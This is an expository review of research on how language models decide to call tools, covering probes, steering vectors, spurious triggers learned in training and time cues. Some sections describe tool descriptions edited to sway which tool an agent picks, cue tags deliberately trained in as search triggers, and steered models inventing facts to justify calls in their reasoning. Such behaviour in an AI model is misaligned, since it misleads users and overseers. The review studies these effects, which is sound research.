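A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a linear probe, researchers collect these activations for many questions and label each question by some property, such as whether the model fails it without help. They then fit one weight to each number, so that the probe's estimate for a new question is

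$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a question's activations lie along that direction.

If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information that correlates with the property. But a model has to represent a question's wording and subject to answer it, so the probe can use those too. A probe trained on last week's news and textbook facts could succeed by detecting dates. Good prediction also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it decides whether to search. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

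*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a signal can be readable in many places where altering it has little effect. The researchers trained detectors to predict when a model would call a tool that didn't fit the request or omit one that it needed. Detectors built on selected neurons (individual units within a layer) were barely better than detectors built on random sets of the same size, with a difference in ROC-AUC of at most 0.011. When the researchers altered the neurons that a detector relied on most, tool use changed no more than in control runs. It did change when they used directions built from the average difference between correct and failed attempts.

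### Probing for the need for a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, ask whether models make needless tool calls because they lack the information to tell whether a call is needed or because they fail to use it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 "environments", each a set of generated tasks with simulated tools. Fifteen have self-contained tasks, and the other three have three-step tasks in which each result feeds the next step. The tasks involve calculations, facts or procedures that may be too large for the model to compute, unknown to it, or too long for it to follow without error, respectively. All come in easy, medium and hard versions. The table shows the five self-contained environments that test knowledge.

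| Environment | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | The capital of France | The coolant class for "Taskforce Nimbus-73" |
| Historical years | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath" |
| Game rules | Squares on a chessboard | Cards in a "Zephyr deck" |
| Hashes (codes computed from a text) | The standard MD5 hash of "hello" | The hash of a random string under an altered algorithm |
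| Ciphers | "SOS" in Morse code | A word in an invented cipher |

Sun and colleagues had six open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters answer every task without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it. On average, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

When tools were available, the models used them freely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then told the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Averaged over the six models, this instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On hard tasks, it removed only 0.35 calls per task but lowered accuracy by 11.1 points. Sun and colleagues call the reduction indiscriminate, which is slightly too strong, since the models gave up fewer calls on the hard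 tasks. Losing a call is also bound to lower accuracy more when the model can't do the task without it. But a model that made good use of information about its own limits would have kept nearly all of its calls on hard tasks.

The probe used activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Sun and colleagues trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others from the same environments. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. Difficulty level alone cannot explain these scores, because the probe still scored 0.83 to 0.91 within the medium-difficulty tasks.

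They also used the probe to influence the models. Depending on the probe's estimate, the system began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. At the middle threshold, this removed 0.48 tool calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

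For Qwen3-4B, the study compared the probe with other ways of choosing the opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could solve the task gave 87.1%, and using the model's own probability of starting a call gave 85.6%. The activations therefore held useful information that neither the model's answer nor its call probability fully reflected. This is the study's best support for the claim that models know when they need tools but do not act on it.

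### How often four small models search when they need to

Cheng and colleagues tested the same claim on real factual questions, though their main experiments used only four models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After applying their ten-out-of-ten rule for need, they gave the models a search tool for TruthfulQA and a calculator for the arithmetic problems. Their published counts give the following rates of tool use.

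| Model | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed | Used calculator when needed | Used calculator when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% (69 of 215) | 18% (108 of 602) | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% (103 of 256) | 34% (189 of 561) | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% (98 of 228) | 21% (122 of 589) | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% (58 of 222) | 17% (104 of 595) | 25% | 31% |

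All four models searched more often on the TruthfulQA questions they needed help with, although the difference for Qwen3-4B is small enough to be chance. They still failed to search on more than half of those questions. But Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator less often on problems it needed help with.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize a different figure, the share of questions on which a model either searched without needing to or failed to search when it needed to. On TruthfulQA, this mismatch rate was 31 to 42%. A model that never searched would be wrong only on the questions that needed a search, which made up 26 to 31%, and each of the four models would have had a lower mismatch rate if it had never searched. The mismatch rate is therefore a poor measure of whether models search according to their gaps, because a model that ignored its gaps could score better than one that responded to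 them weakly.

TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test for internal cues because it measures how often models repeat common human falsehoods. Some of the failures are probably confident false beliefs, which these cues miss.

### Do the models know and not act?

To find out where the mismatch arises, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. They repeated this at every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. If 28% of questions need a search and the probe flags 28%, a score of 0.4 means that about 57% of the flagged questions need a search.

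The action probe reached 0.4 in most places, on both tasks and in nearly every model. The need probe reached 0.4 over broad regions for arithmetic but in far fewer places for TruthfulQA. The pattern was the same in a later test on Llama-3.1-70B that used only the last five tokens. There, the action probe reached 0.4 at 99% of the positions for arithmetic and 90% for TruthfulQA, while the need probe reached it at 86% and 40%.

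The researchers then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the Qwen models, the need and action directions were fairly similar at some earlier positions on arithmetic, but nearly at right angles at the last token in the late layers, where the model is about to produce its output. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity at the last token and final layer was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why a recognized need does not lead to a call.

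The geometry supports less than that. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles, so a value near zero shows only that the probes share no special alignment. Nor does it show that need and action are unrelated. Across questions, the two probes' scores vary together according to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}\cdot\mathbf{h},\; \mathbf{w}_{\text{act}}\cdot\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{act}}$$

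where Σ describes how the activations vary together. This can be large even when the two directions are at right angles. The search rates in the table show that need and action did go together to some extent.

The other main evidence comes from tracing errors. For each question, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's output at the last token and layer as the model's "cognition". They then counted how often this output disagreed with the actual need and with the model's action. In the two models they traced, most mismatches were cases where the probe was right and the action was wrong, and in many of these the probe was very confident.

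But the researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, while the model's calls had not been fitted to those labels in any comparable way. An accurate classifier will usually agree with the truth more often than the model's behavior does, whether or not the model "believes" what the classifier outputs. The tracing also appears to include the questions used to train the probe, about 572 of them for TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, and a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can often fit them all perfectly, even with arbitrary labels. That alone could make errors of "cognition" look rare and the probe look confident.

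In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues used only the 30% of questions held back from training. They forced the model to call the tool when the probe indicated need and blocked the call otherwise, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The last column of the table shows what a model would score if it never called the tool, calculated from the full sets of questions.

| Model and task | Mismatch, model's own choice | Mismatch, following the probe | Mismatch, never calling |
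|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe beats both alternatives in all four rows, so the activations contain information about need that the calls don't reflect. The size of the benefit varies, and for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, the probe was wrong on 16 to 20% of new questions, so errors of "cognition" are not rare. The figures show only that the probe was right and the model's choice wrong on at least 11% of questions for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment measured agreement with the labels, not whether the final answers improved.

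### Reading the model's knowledge or the type of question

Even that advantage does not show that the models know their own gaps, because the probe may be responding to the type of question. Anyone can see that adding 21 and 59 is easier than multiplying 867 by 671, whichever model attempts the problems. The wording of factual questions gives few such clues, and Cheng and colleagues give this as a likely reason why need was easier to detect from arithmetic questions.

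When2Tool is open to the same objection. Its hard knowledge tasks concern invented organizations, treaties and games. Every model lacks these facts, and a reader could often identify the inventions by their names. A model may detect that "Velmorath" connects to nothing it has learned, which is self-knowledge to some extent, or it may detect only that the name sounds like fantasy fiction. A probe that relied on how names sound would not distinguish an obscure real treaty that the model can recall from one that it cannot.

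Sun and colleagues trained the probe on three of the five environments in a category and tested it on all five, including the original three. It controlled tool use about as well as before. They also trained a probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's results. At the closest comparable settings, this probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, while the one trained on the model's own failures gave 84.8% with 0.46. Model-specific labels seem to help a little, but the probe trained on them also had 50% more training examples. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not rule out surface cues.

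The more relevant results come from six standard sets of questions that people might actually ask, on which probes for Qwen3-4B had ROC-AUCs of 0.64 to 0.84, well below the 0.95 for the same model on When2Tool. The probe for TriviaQA scored 0.84, somewhat better than the 0.72 that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for mean entropy with a different model. A probe trained only on When2Tool scored 0.67 to 0.80 on these question sets. It cannot have learned from When2Tool's simulated tasks what kinds of trivia Qwen3-4B gets wrong, so some of its signal is more general. That signal could be the model's doubt, but it could also be how obscure or complicated a question sounds.

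Neither study reports a simple control, which is to predict one model's failures from another model's activations. This is possible because the four models often failed on different TruthfulQA questions. If Qwen3-8B's activations predict Llama's failures as well as they predict Qwen's own, the probe is detecting general question difficulty. If they predict Qwen's failures better, part of the signal is specific to Qwen's knowledge.

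A more decisive control would change what the model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could write several hundred facts about invented treaties, choose half at random, and train the model on those until it answered questions about them reliably. They would fit the probe on other questions and apply it to both halves before and after this training. If the probe detects knowledge, its estimate of the need for retrieval should fall for the facts the model learned and stay roughly the same for the rest; if it detects question type instead, its estimates should be similar for both halves. The untaught half would also show any general shift that training caused in the activations. If the model had a search tool, the same experiment would show whether it searched less as the probe's estimate fell.

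### What sets off a call

None of these studies shows that changing a model's representation of need changes its searches. Cheng and colleagues call their need-probe results correlational. They did steer models along the action direction, by altering activations along it. This corrected 94.5% to 100% of the mistaken choices they tried it on in every condition but one, where it made Qwen3-8B search on 66% of the TruthfulQA questions it had wrongly skipped. They argue that steering the need direction would not be meaningful, since no output faithfully reports a model's belief. But whether the model makes a call is also an output, and it is the relevant one for testing whether the need signal has any effect.

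*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where the call originates. It uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same piece of code but differ in one verb. The model called a tool when the verb was "write" and replied in ordinary text when it was "discuss". The study kept only pairs with this contrast, 500 for each of seven open models. The most detailed analysis used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off, so that the first token of the reply showed whether it was making a call.

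They first copied activations from the "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, one layer and position at a time. Copying those at layer 24 for the last token of the prompt restored the call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference at that point over 300 other pairs:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{write}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

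Adding this "tool-call vector" to the activations for "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from those for "write" prompts stopped every call. The vector also worked on 100 pairs of web-search requests after the researchers adjusted its length, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. The tool-call vector was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it stopped 37% of calls and produced a call in 70% of the cases that had none.

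Gong and colleagues found that the model's tendency to call a tool came from its standing instructions, which included a template showing the format of a tool call, rather than from the word "write". With only that template and a coding task, the model was almost certain to call a tool, whatever the verb. With the role instructions and tool description as well, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutrally worded requests and 0.4% for "discuss" and similar verbs. The researchers broke down the activity of the relevant layers into 655,360 components and found that verbs such as "discuss" activated some that made a call less likely. Switching off the five most influential of these made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

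On this account, a model can search without any internal signal that it lacks the answer. The search tool's presence in the prompt creates a tendency to use it, which the request either suppresses or leaves unchanged. Searching would then be gap-sensitive if recognizing a familiar fact also suppressed the call. Gong and colleagues did not test this, because both prompts in a pair involved the same coding task, so the model's ability to do it did not vary. Their experiments show that the model responds to wording, which is appropriate, since a request to discuss some code may not call for a tool. To test whether this mechanism also responds to knowledge gaps, researchers could compare how far known and unknown facts move the activations along the tool-call vector when the wording is matched.

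Models may not always represent tool use as a single direction. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for code, search and asking the user. Steering with these vectors raised or lowered tool use in five open models, but the tools involved largely different internal features, and individual calls did not align neatly with the vectors.

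Chen and colleagues also found that suppressing tool use lowered accuracy more on questions about current facts than on mathematics. They attribute the difference to the need for outside information. When they suppressed searching in Llama-3.1-8B, its searches per current-facts question fell from 2.05 to 1.50 and its accuracy fell from 56% to 45%. But steering it to search more also lowered its accuracy, to 44%. In Mistral-Nemo, the suppressing vector left the number of searches almost unchanged, at 1.20 compared with 1.19, yet accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Much of the loss may therefore come from disturbing the activations rather than from missing search results.

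### Before the reasoning or during it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they call a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether such a model decides to make the call during this reasoning or before it. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks in which the available tools fit only some of the requests. A probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an ROC-AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

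This does not show that the model decides early, because the probe may have picked up features of the request that will lead the model to call a tool once it reasons about them. For example, if a user asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, anyone who reads the prompt can predict the call.

The researchers therefore built a steering vector from the same early activations, again by taking the average difference between cases with and without a call. They report that steering reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering GLM-Z1-9B toward a call succeeded in 79 of 100 cases on one benchmark, while steering it away from a call succeeded in only 11 of 100 on the other. A vector built from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

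The vector clearly affects calls, but it is less clear at what stage. Esakkiraja and colleagues took it from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote, so a reversal could come from altered reasoning rather than an altered early decision. The strongest push toward a call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it did not, which is some evidence for altered reasoning. Adding the vector only while the model processes the prompt would separate the two explanations.

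Other evidence suggests that models make some decisions during the reasoning. In the same study, the early probe's predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, and the later probe predicted the final action almost perfectly. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the outcome or the early probe was wrong. Agreement was lower for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B. Predictions also got worse soon after the reasoning began, then recovered. Ke and colleagues found that when models reasoned first, the best place to detect wrong or missing calls moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. A fixed early decision would not produce that shift. Most likely, models decide clear cases from the prompt and can decide the others during the reasoning, but neither study sorted its questions by how close the decision was.

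### What written reasoning about a search is worth

The steering experiments show that the reason a model writes for searching, such as being unsure of a date, can be misleading. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With a steering vector added, it reasoned that the user perhaps wanted the volume tool and set the volume to 100. The vector caused the call, but the model's written reasoning did not mention it.

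Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how the reasoning changed. For Qwen3-4B on one benchmark, the two judges gave the same classification in 58 cases where steering had produced a call. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. Where steering had stopped a call, the judges most often found long hesitation. In one such case, the model kept questioning whether "Pleasanton" was a complete address until it gave up on the search for a hair salon. These results show that a plausible argument for a call is not enough to establish why the model made it, but because the steering was artificial, they don't show how often ordinary reasoning hides its causes.

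Models can also fail to act on their written judgments. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but then almost never produced a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The invalid calls were probably a formatting failure, but anyone reading only the reasoning would have counted those tasks as tool use.

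In other cases, writing down whether it needs a tool changes what the model does. Cheng and colleagues had four models answer yes or no to whether they needed a tool, then respond to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and searched on none of them, although it had searched on 27% without the extra step. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, the step changed whether Qwen3-8B used the calculator. The models mostly acted in line with their statements, but those statements were poorly matched to what they could answer. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between stated and actual need ranged from −0.04 to 0.19 for the three models where it could be calculated.

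A sentence such as "I am not sure of this date" can help cause a search even if it doesn't accurately report the model's uncertainty. To test accuracy, researchers can compare how often the model writes such sentences with how often it gets those dates right from memory. To test whether the sentence affects searching, they can replace it with one that expresses confidence, let the model continue, and count how many searches no longer occur.

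## How training can teach a model to search on a cue

A model's training history may explain searches that its written reasons do not. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a text feature that often accompanies rewarded searches can come to trigger searches in other prompts, even if it does not indicate a knowledge gap.

Suppose a model is rewarded in training for 100 searches, all on questions it could not answer from memory, and 100 direct answers, all on questions it could. A meaningless tag appears on 90 of the questions that led to a search and 10 of the others. A model that searched when it saw the tag and answered directly otherwise would choose correctly on 180 of the 200 questions.

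The model's own uncertainty would probably be a worse guide. As a way of telling the two groups apart, the tag has a ROC-AUC of 0.90, while mean entropy reached 0.62 to 0.74 in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The best policy for these 200 questions uses both. Say the model's confidence is right about 75% of the questions in each group, independently of the tag. When the model is confident but the tag is present, the odds that the question is a gap are

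$$\frac{P(\text{gap})}{P(\text{no gap})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 3$$

Searching is then the right choice three times out of four, even though the model's confidence favors answering from memory. Suppose users' questions carry the tag at random. The tag no longer indicates a knowledge gap, but a model that learned this policy will still search for tagged facts it knows, and answer from memory when it is uncertain and the tag is missing.

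Further training may not correct the habit if needless searches do no harm. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, analyze an idealized form of training that rewards only the final answer. For a given question, let *I* be the probability that an attempt uses a tool, *C* the accuracy of attempts that use one, and *D* the accuracy of attempts that do not. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Training increases tool use when the tool improves the answer and reduces it when the tool makes the answer worse. When the model is right with or without the tool, *C* equals *D*, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages searching. The equation treats each question separately, so it does not describe how a habit learned on one question spreads to another.

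Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could zoom in on images or run code. One version used a tool on 75% of test questions but scored 67.7% both with and without tools. Another version started from demonstrations with four or more calls each, and at first it did far worse with tools than without them. After reinforcement learning, it used them on only 5% of questions. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not always increase tool use. *Diversity Over Frequency*, a study of similar visual agents, also found that tool use often faded under standard training. When rewarded for using tools, the agents called them almost every time, with little extra benefit.

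### An experiment with irrelevant tags

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a habit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 difficult math problems from DeepMath. The model could search the web or run Python code. It made eight attempts at each question, and the training method, GRPO, favored attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The reward depended only on whether GPT-5 Nano judged the final answer correct.

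In each training run, the researchers added one tag to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The three tags were a source label that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them affects whether a question requires a search. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag and recorded how often it searched. The problems came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, the school-level set, which was not used in training.

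| Tag used in training | DeepMath, tag present | DeepMath, tag absent | GSM8K, tag present | GSM8K, tag absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The tags alone raised searching by 8 to 39 percentage points. They had almost no effect on the model before training (at most 0.4 points) or on a model trained on the same questions without tags (at most 1.8 points). No mathematics problem had carried a tag in training, so the learned response generalized well beyond the tagged questions. For two of the three tags, the effect was larger on GSM8K, a set the model had never trained on, than on DeepMath. The web-index label had the largest effect overall, but the answer-format instruction had a slightly larger effect on DeepMath.

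A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss this. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of the school problems, and its accuracy was just 1.4 points lower than without the label. Accuracy on the same problems fell by nearly 12 points with the answer-format instruction, but the extra searches could not explain all of that loss.

### Why some tags worked and others did not

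Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment the other way round, adding tags that suggest programming to the mathematics problems: the header of a code notebook, the opening line of a Python script and the word "CODE". These tags did not make the model run Python on factual questions, which suggests that not every feature that accompanies a tool can trigger it. The script line raised Python use by about 5 points, but the increase was nearly the same in a model trained without tags.

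Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, the model became much better at the factual questions but made little progress in mathematics. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well, and suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable to such shortcuts.

A simpler explanation is the size of the reward. Without tags, training raised accuracy on Natural Questions from about 25% to 55%, so attempts with a search must often have scored higher than attempts without one. On DeepMath, accuracy went from 58% to 56%. If running Python rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, *C* and *D* were close together, and there was little reinforcement that could become associated with a tag. If so, the vulnerability depends on how much a tool raises the reward during training, which is different from how capable the model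 is. The experiment compares only two tasks and two tools, so it cannot separate the explanations.

The meaning of the tag also mattered. When the researchers put the programming tags on the factual questions, the tags accompanied search as reliably as the web-index label had, but they raised searching on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. This result is evidence against the simple mechanism, in which only the correlation matters. The model had presumably already learned to associate web indexes with searching in its earlier training, and reinforcement turned that association into a trigger. However, training lasted only 30 steps, and a longer run might also turn an arbitrary tag into a trigger.

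In another set of runs, which used the answer-format instruction, Yang and colleagues weakened the correlation by varying the share of tagged training questions that were paired with search.

| Share of tagged questions that went with search | Rise in searching on DeepMath | Rise in searching on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
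| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The 90% row corresponds to the worked example. In that run, the tag raised the search rate on DeepMath from 1.3% to 13.4%, which multiplies the odds of a search by about 12, close to the example's factor of 9. The rate stayed low because the rest of the question still looked like mathematics, which the model had learned to solve without searching. By the same arithmetic, a 70% share should roughly double the odds, but at that share the effect vanished. Yang and colleagues call this a threshold. They ran each condition only once, so the exact position of the drop between 80% and 70% may be due to chance.

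### A reward for necessary calls

To correct this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano check every tool call during training and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it labeled unnecessary. The effect of all three tags fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved.

The judge received the question, the name of the tool and what the model had sent to it, and decided whether "a competent model" could answer without the tool. It was instructed not to accept double-checking as a reason for a call. Like GPT-4's labels for Self-RAG, these judgments do not depend on what the model in training knows. They work well for a needless web search on an algebra problem, because the type of question is enough to show that the search is unnecessary, but not for an obscure fact that only some models know. The published results for this reward also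 cover only mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would appear to have improved just as much.

Developers can instead balance the data, and the 50% row of the table suggests that this works. If a tag appears equally often on questions that need a search and questions that don't, responding to it doesn't improve the model's performance in training. But developers have to know which feature to balance, and a real training set may contain thousands of candidates.

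The experiment is the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement can create a spurious search trigger. However, it uses artificial tags and a small model, and it tests searches on mathematics problems rather than on facts the model already knows. An experiment closer to the question of knowledge gaps would use factual questions in both training and testing. In training, the tag would appear mostly on questions the model can't answer correctly from memory, and in testing, it would appear on questions about facts the model reliably recalls.

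### Tool descriptions and elapsed time

Models also respond to text in the prompt that is not part of the question. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They tested both orders because position alone had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. When one description claimed that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be called whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used that copy about seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11. Even when the edit only described the tool as "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used that copy four times as often as the other.

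These results concern which tool a model calls, not whether it calls one, because every request in the test needed a tool. GPT-4.1 handled close to 80% of the requests correctly whichever copy it chose. A request to call a tool whenever possible is an instruction, so a model that follows it is not necessarily making a mistake. Choosing a copy because of the maintenance claim is harder to defend, since both copies did exactly the same thing, although a person choosing between two unknown products might also be swayed by it.

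A preference of this kind can arise without any reward. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification service. The model's rate of choosing that service among five equivalent services rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, mostly in the first third of the training. Ordinary text could similarly lead a model to associate certain phrases with web searches before reinforcement learning begins. This would fit the finding that only tags with a suitable meaning worked for Yang and colleagues.

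Whether a model should call a tool again often depends on how much time has passed since the last call. A share price from an hour ago should be checked again, unlike the radius of the Earth. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in 76 settings, each ending with a question that an earlier tool result could answer if it was still accurate. They made three versions of each conversation, with different delays before the last question, and asked people whether the assistant should answer directly or call a tool. They kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed.

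The researchers scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the text did not show the delay, and the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, both when people wanted a call and when they did not.

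The number of turns in the conversation had a clearer effect. Models made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. The researchers suggest that the models treat length as a sign that earlier results are out of date. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models is consistent with this, since fewer than 4% of their traces contained a timestamp. Length is a poor sign, however, because the time between messages can range from seconds to a week.

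A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's choices produced the largest gains, greatly improving small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) in settings they had not trained on. These models could therefore use the information about elapsed time but had not learned to base their calls on it. Their improvement does not show that they now reason about time, because they may have learned a much more useful cue response, calling a tool after a long delay in one kind of setting and a short delay in another.

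### Wording cues and internal cues

A tag, the word "latest" and the length of a conversation are all cues in the text, but a model can also learn to search on an internal signal, such as its own uncertainty. In the worked example, if the model is uncertain on 90 of the questions that led to rewarded searches and on 10 of the others, reinforcement will link searching to uncertainty just as it did to the tag. Training on a model's own failures, as in AdaSearch, encourages this. The resulting model is gap-sensitive, but its searches may still be learned responses to a cue.

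Both kinds of cue act through the model's activations, since even a word in the question can affect a search only by changing them. Only an internal cue can change while the text stays the same, for instance when the model learns the relevant fact.

| Question | Is there a gap? | Model that searches on words such as "current" | Model that searches when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the unit of electric current? | No | Searches | Answers |
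| Who was the mayor of a certain French village in 1950? | Yes | Answers | Searches |
| Who is the mayor of Paris? (The model is sure of an outdated name.) | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Who is the current mayor of Paris? (The same model.) | Yes | Searches | Answers |

Developers sometimes ask for both kinds of response. The search tool description in *FutureMind* (2026), a method for small language models, lists several conditions for a search, including that the model's own knowledge is insufficient and that the question involves the latest data. A model can follow the second condition by recognizing a few words, but it can follow the first only if it has some usable sign of what it does not know.

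### When a wording cue is good evidence

Searching on a wording cue may be reasonable, since even a model that fully understood its own limits would use a word like "latest". The word usually means that the answer is recent, and a librarian cut off from the news for a year would look up any question that contained it. The last row of the table supports this defense, because the word indicates a gap that the model's confidence does not.

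The defense works when the cue is much more common in gaps than in other questions, and when this remains true in use. In their audit, Pathirage and Srijomkwan found time cues in 117 of 200 news questions and one of 200 textbook questions. At those rates, a question with a time cue would be a gap 93% of the time, even if only one question in ten were a gap. But the textbook questions were timeless by design, so their rate is probably far too low for ordinary use. If a tenth of the questions a model can answer contained time cues, the figure would fall to 39%, and most searches on the cue would be needless.

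The defense fails for gaps without a cue. There were 83 of these in the same audit, so a model that searched only on time wording would have missed 42% of the gaps.

Searching on a cue also fails when the cue appears without a gap. The audit's list of time words would flag a question about electric current or the most recent common ancestor of two species. A model that responds to the word alone would search in both cases, whereas one that understands the whole question should not. Years cause a further problem because "2025" indicates a gap for a model whose training text ends in 2024 but much less of one for a model trained in 2026. If developers reuse old training examples for the newer model, it may learn to search for events it already knows about.

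Within their training data, the tags used by Yang and colleagues were as good a sign that search would help as "latest" ever is, because search tended to help on every tagged question. But "latest" has a lasting connection with recent facts, whereas the web-index label was a useful sign only because the researchers added it to those questions. Rewarding correct answers does not distinguish between the two, so a model can learn both triggers in the same way. Ordinary questions therefore cannot show whether a model has learned why a word like "latest" matters. Questions like the one about electric current are more informative because they contain the word but give no reason to search.

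## What would make a search instrumental reasoning, and how to test it

A search is instrumental only if the model represents a goal, such as giving the user a correct answer, and represents that searching would serve that goal. The model must also search because of both representations, so that changing either one would change whether it searches. A question about electric current can show whether a model searches because it sees the word "current". However, a model that searches whenever it is uncertain would still pass this test, because it would correctly answer the question directly even if it never represents what a search achieves.

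To represent something in this sense, a model needs an internal state that carries information about it and affects the model's output accordingly. The state need not be conscious, expressed in words or accurate. For example, a model that wrongly represents its search tool as covering private diaries can still search instrumentally.

Any of these conditions can fail on its own. A model that searches for the number of coins in a user's pocket may have the goal of answering correctly, but nothing suggests that it has considered what the web contains. Another model may represent both the goal and the usefulness of searching, yet search only because the question contains a date. In the same way, a driver can know that seat belts prevent injuries and still fasten one purely out of habit. The habit shows only in unusual circumstances, such as when the driver buckles up to eat lunch in a parked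 car.

### When a search is worth its cost

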